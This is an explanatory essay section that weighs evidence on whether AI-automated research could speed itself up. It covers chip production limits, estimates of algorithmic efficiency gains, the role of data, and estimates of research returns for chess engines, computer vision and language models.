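Wright's law probably explains falling costs better than it explains rising density. Manufacturers learn to waste fewer chips by making the same design many times, but this does not shrink the transistors. Smaller transistors require new designs and equipment. Experience with one generation surely helps with the next, so production also contributes to rising density, though it is hard to say how much.

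Another reason r might be lower for AI designers than for the whole industry is that the paper's measure of effort includes spending on laboratories and equipment as well as people. An r of 5 therefore applies when all of these double together. If AI doubled only the labour, and 1% more labour raised total effort by 0.5%, the return to labour alone would be 2.6.

The estimate is robust to any one of these corrections. For example, r would fall below 1 only if research accounted for less than a fifth of the progress in chips. But several corrections together could bring it below 1. Suppose, using made-up values chosen to be plausible but unfavourable, that useful performance grew at 20% a year instead of 35%, that research caused half of this growth, and that labour has a weight of one half. The return to labour would then be 20 ÷ 6.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.7. So an r of 5 for the industry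 does not guarantee that AI chip designers could sustain an acceleration by themselves.

### Better chips and more chips

Total computing power can grow because chips improve or because companies buy more of them. Only the improvement in chips depends on the returns to hardware research.

Most of the recent growth in AI computing power has come from spending. As an illustration, if an AI company's total computing power triples in a year while the chips on sale do 30% more calculations per dollar than the year before, the company needs about 2.3 times as much hardware by value. Better chips then account for only about a quarter of the growth, measured in doublings. Chan and colleagues compare the scale of AI spending with that of the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

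Spending can raise computing power much faster than research can, but spending cannot grow faster than the economy forever. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a lack of electricity or capital, or slow economic growth, could eventually limit growth in computing power. If the company in the example stopped increasing its budget, the computing power it bought each year would grow by only 30%.

AI could help lift this limit by earning money for its developers or by helping build power plants and factories. This loop depends on profits and construction, so it could run even if chip research had no returns. The rapid growth of AI data centres is therefore not evidence for a high r in hardware.

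### Why high returns do not make a fast loop

An r of 5 means that one doubling of research effort eventually leads to five doublings of the technology, but it doesn't specify how long they take. In Yudkowsky's extrapolation, the chip researchers benefit from each doubling as soon as it happens, but in reality a new idea for a chip has to pass through several slow stages.

Engineers first design the chip and check the design for errors, since a mistake in finished silicon is expensive. A factory then builds the chip layer by layer, which takes months for the most advanced designs. If the design requires smaller transistors, the factory also needs new equipment, some of which only one company can supply. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and it depends on specialised suppliers such as Trumpf, which makes the lasers. A new factory takes years to build.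 Finally, someone has to install the chips in a data centre and connect it to enough electricity.

AI can shorten design more easily than manufacturing or installation. Suppose design takes two years, and manufacturing and installation take another two. Doubling the speed of design would cut the cycle from four years to three, and even instant design would leave a cycle of two years. AI could also speed up construction and manufacturing, but some of the delay comes from physical processes that can't be skipped.

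Ord calls the time it takes to complete one cycle of a feedback loop its generation time. If generation time has a fixed minimum, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, but its growth can still accelerate. For example, if the shortest possible cycle is two years, better designers could make a larger improvement in each cycle. A hardware loop would then advance in a few large steps, with long waits between them.

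The effect of each step is also gradual, because old chips stay in use. If an AI company replaces a quarter of its chips with ones that are twice as fast, its total computing power rises by 25%. It doubles only once the company has replaced them all.

A sudden supply of AI designers also might not speed up hardware progress in proportion. Bloom and colleagues point out that λ may be lower over a short period than over a long one, since duplicated work should be a bigger problem if research doubles within a year. Their data contain no such jump, because research effort grew by about 7% a year from 1971 to 2014, which gave firms time to train staff and build laboratories. An r of 5 is compatible with a λ of 1 and a β of 0.2, but also with a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.08. In the second case, 32 times the effort would make progress only four times as fast at first.

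The size of atoms also sets a limit. Fitting three million times as many transistors on a flat chip of the same size would require placing them about 1,700 times closer together. The most tightly packed transistors today are roughly 50 nanometres apart, so the new spacing would be about 0.03 nanometres, much less than the width of an atom. Chip-makers can stack transistors in layers, but they then have to remove heat from the middle of the stack. The returns measured up to 2014 therefore cannot continue for another 21 doublings by the same means.

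That limit applies to transistors, and other ways of computing might have a higher one. As Guzey and colleagues observe, an economist who asked the same question a century or two ago would have studied mechanical gears or electromechanical relays, and would have learned little about the transistor. A successor to the transistor could again bring large, easy gains at first. But it would probably need new factories and suppliers, so it would be slow to arrive even if AI invented it quickly.

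Hardware can still add to a feedback loop that runs mainly on software, and *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this combination. Over months, however, an AI company has to work with roughly the chips it has already bought or ordered.

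## How fast algorithms have improved, and how much of it needed larger computers

A company that cannot quickly get more or better chips can still make progress by using its chips more efficiently. Algorithmic efficiency, A, measures this progress. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they infer it by comparing models from different years. Their central estimates of the improvement range from less than 2-fold to 20-fold a year. Some of the measured gain appeared only because training runs grew, and some came from better data.

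### What compute does not explain

Economists measure technological progress in whole economies as a residual, the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not account for. Cunningham and colleagues explain that researchers estimate algorithmic progress in the same way, as the improvement in AI performance that growth in training compute does not account for.

Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 chips for a month, and the model scores 60 on a test. By training smaller and larger models with the same methods, the company learns that these methods would need 10,000 chips for a month to reach 70. A year later, it reaches 70 with 4,000 chips for a month. Effective compute has grown tenfold. The company used four times as many chips, so it credits the remaining factor of 2.5 to better algorithms.

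Outsiders can rarely train such a series of models, so they fit a curve to published results instead. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size and its training data:

loss = E + a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^γ

Loss is the model's error when it predicts the next word of a text. N is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text. The other letters are constants.

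Ho and colleagues modeled progress by replacing N and D with effective quantities that grow by a fixed percentage each year, so a 2020 model with a billion parameters can perform like a 2015 model with several billion. They estimated progress by finding the growth rates that best fit the published results. Because training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at roughly the sum of the two rates. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every eight months.

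The data covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and their losses on three standard collections of English text. After comparing about 90 versions of the equation, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold improvement a year, which later researchers usually round to threefold.

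Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, reaches a similar answer by comparing just two OpenAI models, GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025). Both took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The essay uses the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score, and arrives at an improvement of two- to fivefold a year. This range is wide, because over five years twofold a year compounds to 32-fold and fivefold to about 3,000-fold.

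A residual also contains every mistake in the rest of the calculation. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and by the essay's estimate, GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Fivefold progress in a month would compound to about 240-million-fold in a year. Ho dismisses this figure as an obvious outlier, but smaller errors of this kind affect any estimate that relies on a few models.

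Fitting a curve to many models reduces this noise but brings other problems. Developers improved their algorithms while increasing their compute, so the two contributions are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues also assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, which is false. Ho now calls an objection from another researcher, Parker Whitfill, potentially "devastating". He reports that Whitfill has shown how this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

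### From 1.7-fold to 20-fold a year

Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate for image recognition in 2020. According to Ho and colleagues, the pair rebuilt published systems and found that matching AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, then fitted a curve to more than a hundred image-recognition models and found faster progress, equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. The table converts the main estimates to yearly rates.

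| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Image recognition | 2.5-fold | – |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, pre-training only | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Language models, with some post-training | 3- to 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 |
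| Epoch AI (2026) | Language models, all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Other recent estimates are also high. Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate had a median of 16-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Another 2025 study, led by Ho, measured performance with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The study's main method gave sixfold a year, and an alternative gave 20-fold.

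The newer estimates are higher partly because they cover more of the training process. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason and carry out tasks. Ho and colleagues counted only pre-training. Post-training has since become much more important, above all through reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on difficult science and mathematics questions. But companies publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to measure a reliable trend. Ho's tenfold figure for all training is therefore a loosely held judgement.

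The estimates also depend on how performance is measured. A lower loss on Wikipedia articles doesn't translate into a fixed improvement at programming, and if a company trains its models specifically for popular benchmarks, the scores exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work. Ho thinks this should lower the estimates only slightly, because models carry over some of what they learn to new tasks.

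Even estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three that seem to confirm one another: Ho and colleagues' figure, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and a threefold yearly improvement that researchers calculated from the price of using AI models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The first two concern the cost of training a model, while the third concerns the cost of running one, known as inference. The piece attributes most of the fall in inference costs to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one.

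Distillation can also inflate estimates of training efficiency. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capability of its larger "teacher" for 3% of the training compute. Counting only the small model's training gives an efficiency gain of more than 30-fold. But the developer still has to train the teacher first, and distillation doesn't let them build a better model than the teacher with the same compute. In a feedback loop where each generation of AI has to surpass the last, such gains help mainly by reducing the compute needed to run the AIs that do the research.

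For pre-training up to 2023, the most common estimate of algorithmic progress is still threefold a year, though it could be far off. For AI development as a whole, progress has probably been faster in recent years, but the evidence for tenfold a year is weak. The difference matters because the rate of algorithmic progress is the numerator in r.

### The savings from single innovations

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments meant to identify which inventions produced the estimated 2.7-fold yearly gain in training efficiency.

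Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model at a time with an older version. They used a small transformer, the type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that almost all current language models use. For each component, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss without it. The components included newer ways of encoding word order, keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and adjusting parameters during training. Most of them reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

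The savings also overlapped. A transformer with all the improvements needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the type of network that most language models used before 2017. Multiplying the separate savings would predict 21.7 times less. Gundlach and colleagues then included other papers' estimates for techniques they had not tested: twofold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into pieces. The combined saving was about 76-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold saving implied by Ho and colleagues' rate.

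### Gains that grow with compute

Most of the gap between 76 and 22,000 disappears if some improvements save more at larger scales. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. Ten times the compute reduced the avoidable part of the loss by about 19% for a modern transformer but 14% for an LSTM, so the transformer's lead widened as the models grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs typical of 2017, it would have needed about 77 times as much.

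The transformer is thus a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its benefit grows with training compute. The later refinements are not scale-dependent. When Gundlach and colleagues gave a transformer older versions of four components, its loss fell almost as steeply with compute as it did with the newer versions.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times the text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, or 3.2-fold each. People call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model the DeepMind team trained to demonstrate it. Under the older advice, models become increasingly too large for their training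 text as compute grows, so correcting the balance saves more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the saving from an equation and did not test it in training runs. They also had to assume that developers followed the older advice before 2022, which is uncertain for many models.

Applied to a typical notable model of 2023, which took about 10^22 operations to train, the results multiply as follows:

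- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7-fold from Chinchilla scaling
- 2.6-fold from all the improvements that do not depend on scale

The total improvement from 2012 to 2023 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured in doublings, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it, and the transformer alone for 72%. For someone who trained only tiny models of 10^16 operations throughout, the total is about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year, which is slower than Moore's law. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the paper's rates as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier.

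Gundlach and colleagues say that their total falls short of Ho and colleagues' by a factor of 6.5, which better data or untested techniques might explain. The real gap is larger, because the 22,000-fold figure covers only the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Halving every 8.4 months for eleven years would give about 54,000-fold, so the experiments leave a factor of roughly 16 unexplained.

The total is uncertain because it depends heavily on extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final runs took three days on eight chips, so reaching 2023 models means extending the curves across four or five orders of magnitude. If the difference in steepness between LSTMs and transformers were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Developers have also spent years learning how to scale up transformers, while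 hardly anyone has done so for LSTMs, so a well-tuned large LSTM might perform better than the extrapolated curve. These doubts apply mostly to the size of the total, since the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it when Gundlach and colleagues varied the steepness.

### Progress compared with what

The training compute of notable models has grown about fourfold a year. An algorithmic improvement that helps more at larger scales therefore saves more compute each year, even if nobody invents anything new. A company that switched to transformers in 2018 would appear to make algorithmic progress every year afterwards, just by training larger ones.

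However, it appears so only in comparison with an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers of the same size stays at twofold. An estimate of algorithmic progress is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the older method used for comparison.

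The zero in this example may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers that found larger gains from mixture-of-experts models, sevenfold at 10^22 operations in one and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other. In both, the gain increased with scale. If these larger gains are right, progress since 2017 has been faster than Gundlach and colleagues estimated, but even more of it has depended on growing compute.

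### Better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips

A software intelligence explosion would have to run on a fixed stock of hardware, so it matters how well new algorithms work without extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with two formulas, where T stands for training compute. The usual assumption is a product:

capability = A × T

Here, doubling algorithmic efficiency is always as good as doubling compute. Their alternative uses the smaller of A and T:

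capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms now help only while A is below T. The table shows, in arbitrary units, a company that improves its algorithms twice and then doubles its compute.

| | T | A | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Algorithms twice as good | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Algorithms twice as good again | 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
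| Twice the compute | 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Under the minimum formula, the company's second improvement in algorithms doesn't raise capability until the company gets more compute. If T stays at 100, capability cannot exceed 10,000, however good the algorithms become.

The last row shows how growth accounting can go wrong. A researcher who assumes that the product formula is correct will calculate A by dividing capability by compute. If the minimum formula is actually correct, the result is 100 before the company expands and 200 afterwards. The researcher would conclude that algorithms became twice as efficient that year, even though only the hardware changed.

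Cunningham and colleagues chose the minimum formula as an extreme case. In reality, the transformer is better than the LSTM at every scale Gundlach and colleagues tested, so it would have been worth adopting even if compute had never grown. Forethought's notes roughly estimate how much growth in compute mattered, using numbers from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Efficiency doubled about every seven months for developers whose training runs grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months with training runs fixed at 10^18 operations. Almost all of the improvement at that fixed size came from the one-time switch to transformers.

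Cunningham and colleagues also say that those who expect an explosion could reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected larger computers every year. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a fixed amount of compute, and they could not have tested methods that needed more compute than anyone had. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers could change what they look for, as academic groups with small budgets already do to some extent.

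One of Cunningham and colleagues' own figures supports the reply. They report that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. This is about 2.5-fold a year at a fixed level of performance, all of it after the invention of the transformer, and much faster than the small-scale progress in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. The two measures differ, because training time also falls when better code uses more of the chips' capacity, while Gundlach and colleagues count only operations. Better data may also have contributed. Even so, the figure suggests that people can find large savings at small scale.

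Redirecting research may not fully make up for the lack of new compute. AI companies spend billions on chips, so they have always had a strong incentive to find methods that get more out of the same hardware. Epoch AI asks why researchers haven't already found such methods if they are easy to find. Ho concedes that a very large number of brilliant AIs doing research might succeed where people have not, but he leans towards thinking that the shortage of compute would prevent an extreme acceleration.

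Both arguments seem partly right. The historical rate at growing scale is too high for a company with fixed hardware. The rate at fixed scale is probably too low, since the leading companies put most of their effort into something other than fixed-scale improvements. The true rate for a software loop is probably between the two, and if it were half the usual estimate, r would be half as large too.

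Forethought's notes add that past progress may overstate or understate future progress. If larger computers make new kinds of algorithms worthwhile, each increase in scale opens up new ideas, and nobody knows how many the next increase will open up. An explosion that began after training runs had grown from 10^27 to 10^32 operations might produce many improvements that are useless today. Compute would have to grow first, but the software loop could then be stronger than any historical estimate suggests.

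### How much came from better data

Growth accounting counts any gain that compute does not explain as algorithmic progress, including gains from better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that this label is misleading for about the past three years. In his experience, few algorithmic changes in that time had a large effect. The main ones were new stages of training, especially reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and these depend on having suitable data. He thinks most other changes had a tiny effect compared with better data.

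Epoch AI finds the argument largely persuasive. Developers used to train on raw web pages, and now they filter and rewrite text, generate synthetic data with other AI models, and choose material for the tasks they want a model to do well. They also pay heavily for data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. Better data could also explain why models kept improving in the year before the essay appeared, when training compute grew little. Algorithms that become better only with scale would have produced little progress that year.

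Better data might also explain why efficiency rose so much while the models changed so little. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out at the end of 2024, nearly six years after GPT-2. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, training became about a million times as efficient in that time. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with several other refinements, but its basic design is similar to GPT-2's.

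Gundlach and colleagues' experiments cannot test this explanation, because they trained and tested all their models on the same collection of web text. They cite a large comparison of datasets, in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. The comparison's creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. Even that is only a little over three doublings, while Ho and colleagues' total is about 14. Ho also notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

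The benefit of better data may also shrink as compute grows. Forethought's notes describe a paper that found that filtering out low-quality text helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. If this holds for the largest models, experiments on small models overstate how much filtering helps at the frontier.

Data thus probably accounts for a large share of recent progress, particularly in post-training, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most. Ho and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their method could not distinguish better data from better use of the same data. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent algorithms are both important, but he is not sure either fully explains the measured rates of progress.

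### Whether AI can produce better data

If progress depends on data from people, automating the work of AI researchers may not be enough to speed it up. AI companies increasingly buy data from experts. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models that its AI systems can learn from. Having a million automated researchers would not increase the number of such experts or make them work faster.

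Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering text for pre-training gives a one-time boost, because the same web pages can only be cleaned up so far. Post-training data seems easier to expand, because AI systems could help design the tasks that later systems practise on. Chan and colleagues point out that models already learn mathematics and programming from their own attempts, after a program checks which ones succeeded. Much of AI research allows similar checks, because an AI agent can change a training method and measure whether the resulting model improves, while biology often requires slower and more expensive experiments.

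Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines what happens when AI systems become better than the people whose work they learned from. It uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers could easily get from human experts and their work. So far, developers have mostly moved their data closer to this ceiling by discarding poor text or hiring better experts. To get data above the ceiling, AI systems would have to create better examples than any that exist.

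Forethought expects this to be harder but possible. Setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so a system can learn to solve problems that nobody could have shown it how to solve. AI systems could also spend a long time on a problem and then train their successors on the result to reach the same quality faster, though this would use scarce compute.

Today's models understand the transformer well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI systems invent a replacement, no such material will exist, and they may be worse at improving it than they were at improving the transformer. A few papers about the new method would not be enough, since current systems need far more examples than a person does to learn something well. The AI company would have to generate a lot of varied material about each new method until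 someone found a way for AI to learn from less.

Forethought concludes that these problems would slow an explosion but not stop it. Each step might take 50% longer, but if every step lengthens by the same proportion, later steps would still be shorter than earlier ones. In the Jones model, this would lower θ, the overall pace, and leave β unchanged.

The weak point is the assumption that the proportion stays the same. Answers to mathematics problems may remain easy to check as the problems get harder, but research plans could become harder to judge the further they go beyond what people understand. β would then rise, and a loop that would otherwise accelerate could fade. Forethought offers some evidence that the effect is small. In many areas, training data has already come close to the level of the best human experts, and progress there does not seem to have slowed. But there are still experts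 to learn from in those areas, so this is only weak evidence about what happens above expert level.

Companies may feel the shortage before AI can do all the research. Forethought notes that they have plenty of examples of good code but far fewer of good research judgement, such as deciding which experiment to run next. If models cannot generalise from coding to research judgement, a company might have to record its researchers' screens, or build practice tasks for most parts of their work, before it could automate that work.

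## Estimates of the returns to software research

Researchers estimate r for software by comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast the research effort behind them grew. The main estimates for different kinds of software range from 0.8 to 3.5. Most are too uncertain to show whether r is above 1, the threshold above which a loop that runs entirely on AI labour speeds up. This is partly because nobody knows exactly whose work to count as research effort.

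### Fitting the growth model

Estimating r requires records of algorithmic efficiency and research effort over the same years. Researchers then look for the values of λ and β with which the Jones model best reproduces the recorded efficiency gains from the recorded effort. Because real progress is uneven, Erdil and colleagues add random variation to the model and, where they have enough data, choose the values that make the observed history most probable.

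The method can separate λ from β only if growth varies enough. Suppose efficiency doubles steadily every year and effort doubles steadily every two years. Over two years, effort doubles and efficiency quadruples. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the extra effort doubles the growth rate and the extra difficulty halves it, leaving it unchanged. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2, the extra effort raises the growth rate by 32% and the extra difficulty exactly cancels that increase. Both pairs of values produce the same steady growth, so we can infer only that r is 2. Telling them apart would require data from a period in which effort jumped or fell.

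Real records are often nearly as steady as this. In the data that Bloom and colleagues used for the whole US economy, the number of researchers and the level of productivity have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that these 67 years of data are only as useful for separating λ from β as about three independent observations. They also could not rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). The r of about 0.3 for the US economy therefore depends on assuming that researchers caused the growth.

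### Computer chess

The best data on software come from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers keep improving. Its developers estimate how many rating points each new version gains. They also know that each doubling of computer speed adds about 99 points. Erdil and colleagues therefore counted a version that plays 99 points better on the same computer as twice as efficient. This gave them 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024, whereas most fields have only an average growth rate.

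Stockfish also has an unusually good record of effort. Developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, which spreads the work over many computers, and Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed per day. This number rose and fell over the years instead of growing steadily, so they could estimate both parameters. They found a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, which makes r about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

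Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55% a year by the 23% annual growth in the number of tests would have given an r of 2.4, almost three times the estimate of 0.83. At an r of 0.83, effort that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% in the long run. According to the fitted model, Stockfish improved faster than that because it still had many easy improvements left, and its progress would have slowed down later.

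The chess estimate is a little over one standard error below 1, so it suggests that the feedback loop fades but doesn't rule out that it accelerates. The evidence that effort mattered is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but when Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80% of the data, a version in which effort matters predicted the rest only slightly better than one in which it doesn't. Cause and effect could also run the other way if volunteers run more tests when they see promising ideas. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this, and it could bias the result in either direction.

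### Other kinds of software

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject, according to OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. Their study does not cover language models, but Chan and colleagues report later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that do. The table gives the central estimates of r.

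| Field | What improved | Measure of effort | r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess, 2013–2024 | Computing needed to play at a given strength | Tests per day | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Training compute needed | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Amount of practice needed | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
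| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Running time | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Running time | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | Training compute needed | Authors of papers | 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

In reinforcement learning, AI systems learn by trial and error. SAT solvers look for a way to make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best use of limited resources, for example in planning deliveries. SAT solvers and linear programming are useful for comparison but have little to do with how companies build AI models. The interval for chess is an approximation based on its standard error.

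With one average growth rate per field, no method can determine λ and β from the data alone. Erdil and colleagues therefore started from very weak assumptions, under which r had a 90% chance of being between 0.03 and 37, and updated them on that single observation. This narrowed the range considerably, but the resulting estimates stay fairly close to the simple ratio of growth rates, which is 1.45 for computer vision and 1.66 for reinforcement learning. They may therefore overstate r, as the ratio did for chess. If the ratio overstated r by as much in these fields, only SAT solvers would still be above 1. There is no particular reason to expect exactly the same error, but the data don't rule it out.

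The high figure for SAT solvers is also less certain than its interval suggests. It depends on a two-year doubling time, which Erdil and colleagues inferred from the usual doubling time for Moore's law and another paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

The estimate for language models is the most relevant, and its interval lies just above 1. But averaging Ho and Whitfill's results over three areas of AI gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. A λ above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, the opposite of stepping on toes. More likely, the data barely constrain λ. In Erdil and colleagues' results for computer vision, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.3 to 6. In a forecast that takes λ from such estimates, the speed of an acceleration is therefore much more uncertain than r.

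### How Forethought arrives at 1.2

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of Erdil and colleagues' paper, gives most weight to chess, which has the best data, rather than to the field most like modern AI. It concludes that the evidence for an explosion through software alone is not strong, partly because hardware and software have improved at similar rates, which could mean that new algorithms depend on better hardware.

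Forethought's March 2025 report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, relies more on computer vision, which is closer to the leading AI systems. It also gives a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, so r would be about 4. Eth and Davidson advise treating this figure with great caution.

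They then argue that the estimates leave out a lot of progress. Post-training and methods that let a model think faster multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities might double it again. Their best guess is an r between 1 and 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 for a company with a fixed stock of hardware.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, makes these adjustments one at a time.

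| Adjustment | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start from computer vision | 1.4 | Erdil and colleagues' estimate |
| Better training makes AI more capable, not just cheaper (×2) | 2.8 | Judgement, guided by two kinds of study |
| Post-training improves as well (×1.45) | 4 | Judgement |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| New algorithms have to work on a fixed amount of hardware (×9/16) | 1.7 | Two measured rates of progress |
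| Returns get worse as software nears its limits (−0.5) | 1.2 | Calculation from a guessed limit |

The first adjustment converts better training into an equivalent number of AI researchers. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train a model with twice the effective compute. The adjustment depends on how many doublings of the number of AI researchers would speed up research as much. Davidson and Houlden cite small machine-learning experiments that suggest about 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity that suggest about 2.5, and they choose 2. Chan and colleagues assume 1, which would lower the final median from 1.2 to 0.6.

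Davidson and Houlden chose the factor of 1.45 for post-training by judgement, without a calculation. They reason that faster thinking could matter a lot, but that gains from post-training may be limited without a better underlying model. The reduction from 4 to 3 for experiments is also a judgement. More computing power has let researchers run more experiments the size of GPT-3 each year, but not more experiments the size of the newest models, because those models have grown too. Their assumption that labour provides only half of research effort, and computing power the rest, would suggest a larger reduction.

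The adjustment for fixed hardware has the best evidence. Hernandez and Brown held performance fixed at AlexNet's level and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of nine months comes from models of many sizes, so it includes gains that appeared only at larger scales. But the two studies also cover different years and use different methods, which could explain part of the gap.

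For the last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden guess that software could still become about ten billion times as efficient, which is ten successive tenfold improvements. They assume that r falls by the same amount with each improvement and reaches zero after the tenth, so from a starting value of 1.7 it falls by 0.17 each time. They expect about three of these improvements by 2030, which would lower r by about 0.5.

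They then set a range by dividing and multiplying the median by three, from 0.4 to 3.6. Within it, they treat each doubling of r as equally likely, which implies a chance of about 60% that r is above 1. Even with such a wide range, that probability depends on the median, which in turn depends on choices that other people could reasonably make differently. Leaving out the factor for post-training would lower the median to about 0.8, and starting from chess instead of computer vision would lower it to about 0.7. If better training were worth 2.5 doublings of the workforce, the median would rise to about 1.5. The measured part of the evidence does not settle whether r is above 1.

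### Whose work counts as effort

Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light among their case studies. They gave up because the improvement came from research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not work out how to add up all that research. The same problem arises in AI. The transformer, for example, relies on shortcuts between its layers, called residual connections, that researchers developed for image recognition. Counting only the people who work on language would attribute to them an improvement that came partly from image recognition research.

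Counting more people does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a new field grows from 100 to 1,600 authors while its technology doubles six times. Effort has doubled four times, so r is 1.5. A neighbouring field that supplied some of the ideas grew from 1,000 to 2,000 authors in the same period. With both fields included, effort has doubled only 1.7 times, and r is 3.5. But the broader count includes many authors whose work never helped. New fields start small and grow fast, so a narrow count usually gives a lower r than a broad one. Chan and colleagues point out that omitting a neighbouring field does not distort the estimate if its workforce grew at the same rate.

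Academic research creates a similar problem. AI companies use it, but a calculation based only on their own staff and chips leaves it out. If academic research has grown more slowly than the companies' own research effort, total effort has too, and r is higher than the calculation implies. The correction would be small if most academic ideas do not work on the largest models.

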